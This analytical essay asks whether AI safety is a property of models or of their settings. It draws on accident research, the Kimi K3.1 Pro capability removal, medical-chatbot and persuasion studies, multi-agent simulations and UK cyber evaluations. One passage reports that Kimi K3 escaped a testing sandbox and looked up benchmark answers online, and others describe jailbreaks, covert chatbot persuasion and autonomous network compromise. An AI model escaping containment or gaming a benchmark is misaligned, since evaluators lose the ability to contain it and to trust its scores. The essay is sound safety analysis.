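Much of the evidence for the sociotechnical view comes from accident investigations. Investigators find, for example, that managers ignored a warning or that nobody had trained the night shift, and such findings are taken as evidence that organisations cause accidents. Perrow points out that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident. He gives the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, which government inspectors declared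 very safe shortly before an accident. They returned after the accident, found "an accident waiting [to] happen", and fined the company.

In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 chemical plants have a major accident, and investigators find bad management at 17 of the 20. Whether bad management raises the risk of an accident depends on how common it is at the other 980 plants, which the investigators' reports don't cover. If 833 of those plants are also badly managed, the risk is 17 in 850 at badly managed plants and 3 in 150 at the rest, or 2 percent either way, so management made no difference. If only 196 of them are, the risks are 17 in 213 and 3 in 787, and a badly managed plant is about 21 times as likely to have an accident.

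Something similar happened with real regulations. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) recounts that European officials found management failures behind more than 85 percent of reported major accidents. In 1996, the European Union and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both adopted rules requiring dangerous sites to have safety management systems. The American workplace safety agency had issued its own standard in 1992 and expected it to cut the risk by 80 percent within six to ten years. The first data showed no clear fall in accidents in either Europe or the United States.

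Rosenthal and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either management was not the underlying cause, or companies had not adopted "effective" management systems. Like most practitioners, they preferred the second. But the rules gave no way to tell in advance whether a system was effective. Without one, any accident can be blamed on an ineffective system, and no evidence can count against the theory. Rosenthal and colleagues recognised that the belief needed testing, and proposed comparing sites that had accidents with sites that did not, to see which features of management predicted the difference. They added that one company's record would not be enough, because the average American site reported an accident only about once in 40 years.

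Later figures were more encouraging. According to the EPA's summary of *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, accidents became less frequent over a decade at about 10,000 sites continuously covered by the agency's rule. Because all of these sites were covered, the decline alone cannot show that the rule caused it.

*Does Everyday Safety Prevent Catastrophic Loss?* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) reports a stricter test. Many practitioners believe that a company that prevents everyday injuries has the kind of culture that also prevents explosions. The researchers matched injury records with accident records for 1,086 American chemical sites. After adjusting for how hazardous each site was, they found no statistically significant link in either direction. The adjustment mattered because poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, while refineries are the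 other way round. Without it, sites that had accidents with deaths, evacuations or other serious consequences had 24 percent fewer everyday injuries than the rest. Only 53 sites had had such an accident, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but its evidence did not support this popular claim about organisations.

Researchers have tested other organisational claims in ways that could have shown them to be wrong. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, a review of research on some 15,000 American sites, reports that accidents were more common where the parent company had more debt relative to its equity, and less common where it had higher sales. Debt may not be the cause, but the researchers examined sites with and without accidents, so they could have found that debt and accidents were unrelated.

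Choosing cases by their success can also mislead researchers. The research on high-reliability organisations that Dietterich recommends to AI developers began with places that had excellent safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Leveson and colleagues point out that selecting cases this way cannot show which practices made them safe. These organisations also had unusual advantages, including technology that was stable and well understood, which few people would say of AI. Hopkins adds that nobody has identified clear examples of high-reliability organisations to test the theory on.

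For AI, the remedy is a comparison group. If investigators find that a company rushed the release of a harmful chatbot, they should also look for rushed chatbots that did no harm. Such cases are hard to find because nobody writes reports about them. Even when an account of one accident is correct, recommendations for prevention need evidence from beyond that accident, as Hopkins argues.

### Judging a framing by what it finds

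Defenders can also reply that the sociotechnical view is a framing that directs attention, so evidence can't refute it and people should judge it by what it helps them find. Silvast and Kelman defend normal accident theory on similar grounds. They think engineers should learn it even if it is a truism, because society does not behave as though it were true. They have a point, since even obvious truths can need deliberate attention, as when pilots check their fuel.

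This reply works for the framing but not for the claims about tests and remedies, which are about the world and can be false. A writer who claims that tests of the model mislead, and then answers contrary evidence by saying "it is only a way of looking", is no longer defending that claim.

Judging a framing by its usefulness is also harder than it sounds. The Sepsis Watch researchers made a real discovery about the nurses' role, but crediting the framing with it would require showing that an ordinary usability test would have missed it or cost more. Perrow credits his theory with helping to stimulate a vast literature, but the size of that literature doesn't show that the theory revealed hazards people would otherwise have overlooked.

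In a fair trial, two teams would spend the same four weeks assessing the same chatbot, one using a sociotechnical method and the other using the company's usual one. Each would list the hazards it expected, and the organisers would later count how many occurred in use. Suppose the sociotechnical team listed 40 hazards, of which 6 occurred, and the other team listed 12, of which 5 occurred. The sociotechnical team would have found one more real hazard but raised 27 more false alarms. That might be well worth it if the extra hazard was a missed stroke, but not if it was a confusing menu.

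A practical problem with the trial is that a company that fixes a hazard on the list will never see it happen. The organisers could avoid this by using an older system whose failures they know but the teams do not. They should also set the boundary of the study and define a real hazard before the teams begin, so that neither side can adjust them after seeing the results.

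## Is safety ever a property of the model itself?

Some supporters of the sociotechnical view think it makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe before knowing who will use it and for what. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case most directly in *AI safety is not a model property*. At the time, companies were spending heavily on *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release, and policymakers were looking for a threshold of training computation above which a model should count as risky. Narayanan and Kapoor thought these efforts could achieve only limited results because they were based on the assumption that safety is a property of models.

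### The phishing email

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a person using public information. But such an email might say only that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to click a link, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows to the model.

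The model therefore lacks the one fact that separates the two cases. If it writes the email, it will sometimes help a criminal, and if it refuses, it will also turn away the colleague and the marketing department. Better training can't remove this choice, because the two requests may be identical. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but that wouldn't solve this problem, because the phisher doesn't need the model to break any rules.

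Narayanan and Kapoor give two more examples. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary synthetic biology, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. This can work better than lying. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

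They conclude that defences against misuse must be "primarily" outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links have been stopping phishing for a couple of decades, whether a person or a model wrote the email. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's history. Its investigators can then consider hundreds of requests, and perhaps an actual attack, whereas the model has to judge one request at a time. Red teaming would still be useful as an early warning of what attackers can do.

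Another way to supply the missing fact is to check who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying a user's identity or employer, which is harder to fake than a claim typed into a prompt. The model could then answer a question from a hospital's security team that it would refuse to answer for a stranger.

### When it is worth refusing everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They agree that studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice, so the patient chatbot's wrong answers fall largely outside their argument. They also make exceptions within misuse. One is sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are wrong whatever anyone does with them. Another is reciting memorised copyrighted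 text. They also say that red teaming and training models to behave well are not useless.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception too. A reader pointed out that a model has no way to determine whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the correction, but added that many developers do block all such images and that this is a worthwhile trade-off. So a lack of context doesn't always rule out a defence inside the model, depending on how serious the resulting mistakes are.

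Suppose 10,000 people ask for an urgent email with a link in it, and 50 of them are phishers. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from attackers, *H* the extra harm done by helping one attacker, and *B* the cost of turning away one innocent person. If the model can't tell the requests apart, refusing them all is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Here *p* is 0.005, so refusal makes sense only if helping a phisher does more than 199 times as much harm as turning away an innocent person. It probably doesn't, since the phisher could write the email himself. Most people lose little when a model won't draw a nude, so *B* is small for intimate images and the same rule may favour refusal.

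The biological example then looks weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They say a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist, but a developer doesn't have to be sure. Suppose one in a million people who ask a narrow question about making a virus more contagious wants a weapon. Refusing that question is still worthwhile if helping that person does over a million times as much expected harm as turning away a researcher. This is quite possible with a weapon that could kill millions, and the model can still answer ordinary questions about cells.

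Models also have more information about how their output will be used than they did in 2024. Back then, a chatbot typically wrote the phishing email and the attacker did the rest. An *agent*, a model that carries out longer tasks with software tools, might also collect the victim's details and build the fake login page, so it would have evidence that the email was part of a scam. A careful attacker could still split the work between accounts so that each request looks innocent.

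### Dobbe's stronger claim

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. His paper responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI. The report's glossary defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". Dobbe objects that this confuses safety with reliability. A single component can be reliable, but he treats safety as a property of the whole system, as Leveson and colleagues do.

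Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. Weather models make mistakes, and aviation copes because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. But Dobbe doesn't discuss a limit of this second example, that crews can cope with some bad forecasts because most forecasts are good.

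Dobbe concludes that people can design safety into systems but "never solely into AI models", and that a model cannot be safe in isolation. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he neither limits this claim to misuse nor names exceptions. He wants engineers to start from what a particular setting requires and work down to what the model must do. Nobody can do this for a product meant for every setting, which is one reason he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

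If Dobbe's "solely" means only that work on the model is never enough, the facial recognition example supports him. He also accepts that changes to the model, its filters and its interface may reduce various risks. His claim that no model is safe in isolation is stronger, but it follows largely from his definition of safety.

His own advice also suggests that safety depends partly on the model. For many dangerous settings, he prefers building simpler models to using general-purpose ones, because engineers can design around simpler models more easily. If that is true across many hospitals and power stations, an engineer can usefully compare the safety of two models before she knows which hospital will use them.

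### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with a number of their points but rejects the blanket statement in their title. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, while other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that finding the best place for each takes skill.

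This is sensible advice, and Narayanan and Kapoor already follow some of it when they say that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children. People still disagree about which cases are the rule and which are exceptions. They can settle that only one hazard at a time, by comparing the drawbacks of each defence and how much harm it prevents.

O'Keefe's reading of "model property" is weaker than it sounds, though. A change to a model might prevent harm even if safety always depends on the surroundings too. Similarly, a town can reduce drownings by fencing a pond or by teaching children to swim, but even if both work, that wouldn't show whether the danger was in the pond.

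### Fragile glasses and dangerous models

The fact that a model does harm only when someone uses it doesn't prove that the danger lies outside the model. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Philosophers call fragility a *disposition*, meaning a property that shows itself only under certain conditions, such as a blow. It still has a basis in the glass itself, in the material's structure and the tiny cracks on its surface, which is why a tempered glass of the same shape may survive a fall that shatters an ordinary one.

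The ability to write an *exploit*, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer, resembles fragility in this respect, since it shows only when someone asks for an exploit. But the ability has a basis in the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so copying the weights to another computer copies the ability too. Tools make some difference, since a model that can run its code and try again usually does better than one that can't.

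A model's danger is more like a key's power to open a door, which the key loses if the owner changes the lock, even though the metal is the same. An exploit works only on computers that have the flaw it targets, and it becomes nearly useless once their owners install the fix. So the capability is mostly in the model, but the danger also depends on the computers.

A *lack* of capability is different, because it protects people in every setting. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports on 41 of the tasks, which involved the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never made the engine run code of the attacker's choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average. A model that can't write such an exploit can't supply one to anybody,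 which is a kind of safety in the model itself. But it protects against only one hazard, and better tools or more attempts might have changed the result. A lack of capability can't offer similar protection against phishing, because phishing only requires the ability to write a good email.

*The Open-Weight Problem* explains that much safety training teaches a model to refuse to use what it knows, without removing the knowledge. This is like packing the glass in bubble wrap, which makes it less likely to break but no less fragile. That may be enough while the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, but if the developer publishes them, anyone who downloads the model can undo the training.

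Some dangers don't need a malicious user. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) recounts how K3 got out of a *sandbox*, a closed-off testing environment, in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The phishing argument has little bearing on this because no attacker was hiding anything from the model. The escape required a gap in the sandbox, just as a glass needs a blow to break, but the tendency to look for answers that way was the model's own.

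### What Moonshot removed

Two months later, while preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to change the model itself and not just the safeguards around it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this extra training increased. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but this seems too generous because the practice tasks included security.

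Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model in-house on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
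| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The difference between 90.5 and 81 percent is good evidence that a developer can reduce a dangerous capability by changing the model, because the two versions were similar apart from the removal and were given the same test. The reduction also stays with the weights wherever they go, unlike monitoring by the developer. The model was still strong at programming. The released version scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

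But most of the capability remained. The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker with ten flaws like those in the test could expect about eight working exploits instead of nine. Exploit writing may draw heavily on general programming skill, in which case Moonshot could hardly have removed much more of the capability without making the model worse at programming. Or K3 may have learned a good deal about hacking before the extra training began. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

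The change also does not determine who uses the model or for what. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention, but the same skill in finding flaws is also useful to attackers. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, points out that a developer is less able to restrict access, watch for misuse or update safeguards once the model's files have spread. Someone who has the files could also train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

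Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that extend hacking ability beyond what is already available, not to make a harmless model. Maier reports its claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard compares the model with what else is available. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar recommendation in 2024, which was to assess a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. By that standard, a score of 81 percent might be acceptable in October 2026 even though it would have been alarming two years earlier.

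Comparing capabilities alone can understate how much an open model helps hackers. When CAISI compared K3 with American closed models, the closed models ran without the safeguards on their public versions. A hacker using a public version would face those safeguards, and the company could close his account. He might therefore get less help from a closed model that solves 90 percent of the tasks than from an open one that solves 81 percent.

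The Kimi results also make one of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements look dated. In 2024 they reported that open models added little cybersecurity risk, specifically in finding software flaws automatically. That may have been true of the models they had in mind, but K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks and its successor solved over four fifths, both against the same software. If a risk assessment has to change because the models have changed, then the model is an important part of what people are assessing.

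### A portfolio of defences

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were describing their position differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study how institutions adapt to advanced AI. They favour a broad portfolio of defences, of which *alignment*, the work of making models behave as people intend, is "only one part". Their emphasis is still not on the model, as they want resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central.

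One of their reasons, which doesn't depend on the phishing argument, is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if Moonshot had cut its model's score to zero, an attacker could have used DeepSeek's, which solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks. Repairing flaws faster would help against attackers using either model, and against a skilled hacker who uses neither. This is a strong reason for defences outside the model, and it would hold even if every developer could make its own model perfectly safe.

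Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that such defences leave the rest of society to adapt to risks that developers create. The defences also take time to put in place, and changes to models can provide some of that time. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a hospital needs three months to replace its vulnerable software, it is much better off with a six-month gap than with a one-month gap.

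## Do studies of AI in use find what tests of the model miss?

Several research teams have compared an AI system's performance in a test with its performance when people use it or when it works alongside other AI systems. Some of the results show only that context matters. A stronger result would show that context changes how models rank, as nurse review did for one of the invented pairs of chatbots.

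### Patients who consult a chatbot

A study led from the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), closely resembles the example of the chatbot that advises patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in a medical scenario, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that would fit.

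The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models a whole scenario and asked the same questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A health service relying on the models' own scores would have wrongly expected the chatbot to help in these scenarios.

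On average across the three models, the chatbot named a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations. So of the 60 percentage points lost, roughly 26 were lost because the model never named a relevant condition, and the other 34 because the person left out of their answer a relevant condition the model had named. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those people mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made it difficult to choose the right condition, since they suggested about two per conversation and only a third of these suggestions were correct. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

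The 60-point gap is for naming conditions, but a patient's safety depends more on what she does. The gap for choosing an action was only about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The models alone chose the wrong action in almost 44 percent of cases. Testing them on these ten scenarios, without recruiting any participants, would therefore have revealed much of the safety problem, enough for a developer to see that the models weren't ready to advise patients.

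Developers typically measure a model's medical knowledge with exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 questions from MedQA, a popular set based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios they gave to users. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions that matched a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using that model got the scenario right.

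The study also tried a cheaper substitute for real people: a second language model played the patient and consulted the first. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right action 57 percent of the time. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Across scenarios, their results were only weakly related to those of real people for choosing an action, and unrelated for naming conditions. This is evidence against the idea that a developer could make up for missing context by rerunning the test with a simulated user, at least with the simulations of that time.

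The participants were healthy volunteers playing a part, so nobody was frightened or in pain. The models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. A model that questioned patients as a doctor does might recover much of the lost 26 points.

### Did the order of the three models change?

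Bean and colleagues used three models, so their results also bear on rankings.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition, talking with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right action, alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Command R+ ranked last at naming conditions by itself but first when talking with people. The figures for conversations have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the order there could be chance. Despite the model's higher score in conversation, people who used it listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

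For choosing an action, however, the ranking of the models stopped mattering rather than reversed when people used them. GPT-4o by itself scored 16 points higher than Llama 3, a gap that would normally decide which one a health service buys. Yet none of the three groups of users differed significantly from the control group, because people lost most of what the better model had to offer. The study therefore shows that context matters, but gives only weak evidence that it changes how models rank.

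Medical training doesn't reliably close the gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises, 50 physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In a later experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being told beforehand that some of its answers or citations were wrong. They became more accurate overall, but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. These trials show that the benefit of a model varies with who uses it and for what, but they don't compare models, so they can't be used to rank them.

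### Telling the evaluator who is asking

A cheaper way to bring in context than watching 1,298 people is to keep the test on the developer's computers but tell the evaluator about the user. For example, a strict diet plan may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with a history of eating disorders, and an evaluator who sees only the plan can't tell whether it is safe for the user.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety ratings of AI answers depend on knowing who the user is. The researchers wrote health and finance questions based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, where high meant several compounding problems, such as debt together with illness and isolation. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the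 safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once using a particular client's profile.

The same answers received different safety scores depending on what the evaluator knew about the client. They typically scored 5, or "safe", when rated for a generic user, but 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when rated for highly vulnerable clients. For clients with low vulnerability they scored 5 or 6, so the generic rating was, if anything, too harsh.

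Kempermann and colleagues found that telling the model about a client's circumstances only partly solved the problem. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. With five facts, the ratings for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference. For health questions, the two lists were nearly the same, sharing 4.5 of their top five facts on average.

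These ratings should be treated more cautiously than Bean and colleagues' results because no human expert checked them and nobody acted on the advice. An AI judge that reads about a client's poverty and illness may mark down almost any answer. Some low-vulnerability clients got higher scores, so extra information didn't always lower the rating, but that doesn't rule out this bias. The drop appeared for all three models in both fields, which suggests that context matters but gives no sign that it changes which model is safest. A debt charity, for example, could still learn that a model's "safe" rating may not hold for the people it serves.

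### Persuasion by assignment and in everyday use

Experiments on persuasion already include people, but researchers usually assign each participant to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their mind, then measure their opinions afterwards. Chatbots do extremely well in such experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of these experiments, with 6,923 people. AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when these experts picked the issue and researched it in advance.

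*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

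The effect of an open conversation fades, but probably not enough to explain the difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. In this case, considering the wider setting made the technology look less dangerous than the tests did. The case also shows that including people in a test isn't enough if the researchers choose what those people discuss.

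The experiment does not show why the covert chatbot had so little effect. Covert arguments may be weak, or the chatbot may have had few chances to make them because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the second explanation is right, a chatbot that raised the subject itself could have a much larger effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation. Models instructed to argue for one side clearly moved people's views, but ordinary informative conversations had no detectable effect. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted opinions even when the model was not instructed to persuade.

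Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't shown up in the real world. This lack of observed persuasion is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, since a successful covert campaign might leave few traces.

Velez and colleagues varied the setting but kept the model the same, so their study tests the effect of context and doesn't rank models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Those experiments don't show whether that order would hold over eight weeks of everyday use, and the order may not matter much if hardly anyone's opinion changes.

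### One agent for everyone, or one each

The clearest evidence that rankings can change comes from simulations of AI agents. The agents people delegate tasks to increasingly have to share things, such as a budget or a calendar, with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team of agents, one per user, that could message one another. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used tasks that current models can do individually.

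The teams did worse in all four settings. In one, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, so somebody had to decide which jobs mattered most. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team of them achieved 30 percent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of 4 to 25 percent in teams of 16. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size.

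Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where an agent had to move someone's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. It succeeded only if the urgent patient was seen in time and the other patient got a new date. Each urgent patient gave all the relevant facts in one call in half the scenarios, and over two to five calls in the rest. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| | All facts in one call: single agent | All facts in one call: team | Facts over several calls: single agent | Facts over several calls: team |
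|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |

A clinic that chose its model by how well a single agent copes when patients call several times would choose GPT-5.6 Sol, which leads Opus 5 by 8 points. If each patient then brought a separate agent, Sol would come third, 13 points behind Opus 5. Two of the ten pairs of models change order between these two conditions.

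The way patients report their symptoms makes an even bigger difference. Among the teams, Sol is best and Opus 5 worst when patients give all the facts at once. When the facts arrive in pieces, Opus 5 is best, and seven of the ten pairs change order. Some of the gaps are small, such as Opus 5's lead of about two points over Qwen, so one or two reversals could be chance. But Sol goes from 22 points ahead of Opus 5 to 13 points behind, which is hard to attribute to chance. This is the stronger kind of result, in which a clinic could not choose a model from any single score.

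Paliskara and colleagues found the reversals by running models in a simulation, though, not by studying real patients, and any developer could do the same before release. The evidence counts more against relying on a single test score than against testing models in advance. A developer would still have to know that patients often remember things after they hang up, and would learn that sooner from a receptionist than from a benchmark.

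The team's poor results did not prove that the models lacked some ability, since the same models did better with more instructions. Paliskara and colleagues also told every agent not to pass urgent patients off to alternatives, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across both kinds of clinic scenario, success rates rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5 teams. Both then did better than the single agents had.

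A simpler experiment shows how a group's result can differ even when its members behave in the same way individually. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. Suppose each agent picks A three quarters of the time. If the agents choose independently, the group completes about 7.4 of the eight possible jobs on average. If they all choose alike, the group sends everyone to A three quarters of the time and everyone to B otherwise, so the average is

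0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

A test of one agent would find the same rate of choosing A in both cases. The researchers observed this kind of effect with real models by giving the nine agents either the same random number or different ones. The agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the groups' results differed markedly. This difference is an emergent property in the strict sense, and the experiment isolates its cause, which most accident reports cannot do.

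People may escape such problems because they differ from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared warning led AI agents to keep avoiding a road that had become the better choice. Of 240 human participants, 129 kept their average time below 60 minutes, and no agent did. With a milder message, groups of agents running the same model split fairly evenly between the roads, so identical agents don't always crowd onto one road. The exception was GPT-6 Luna, whose agents chose alike even with the milder message.

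### Same network, different models

Sometimes the result depends almost entirely on which model is used. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

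The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. An alert team might have stopped some of the attacks.

These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain the difference between the models. Active defenders could reduce the newer models' success rate, but they would hardly help GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed even without them. A harder setting could therefore narrow the gap but is unlikely to reverse it. In an easier setting the gap might disappear, because all three models could compromise a badly neglected network. How much the model matters depends partly on the network, and it matters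 most to organisations whose defences can stop older models but not newer ones.

The institute kept the network fixed and changed the model, so it could only find an effect of the model. Velez and colleagues did the opposite, so they could only find an effect of the setting. Neither result refutes the other, and adding up studies of each kind won't show which factor matters more. Testing for a change in ranking requires varying both, as the clinic simulation did.

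Earlier tests had already ranked the two models correctly. In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model had a success rate of 39 percent on hard challenges, against 17 percent for the older one, and 59 percent on a test of complete attacks, against 27 percent. A company relying on these figures would have correctly expected GPT-6 Astra to be more dangerous, but would not have expected it to succeed every time and GPT-5.6 Sol to always fail. However, this is one test predicting another, and neither involved real defenders or victims.

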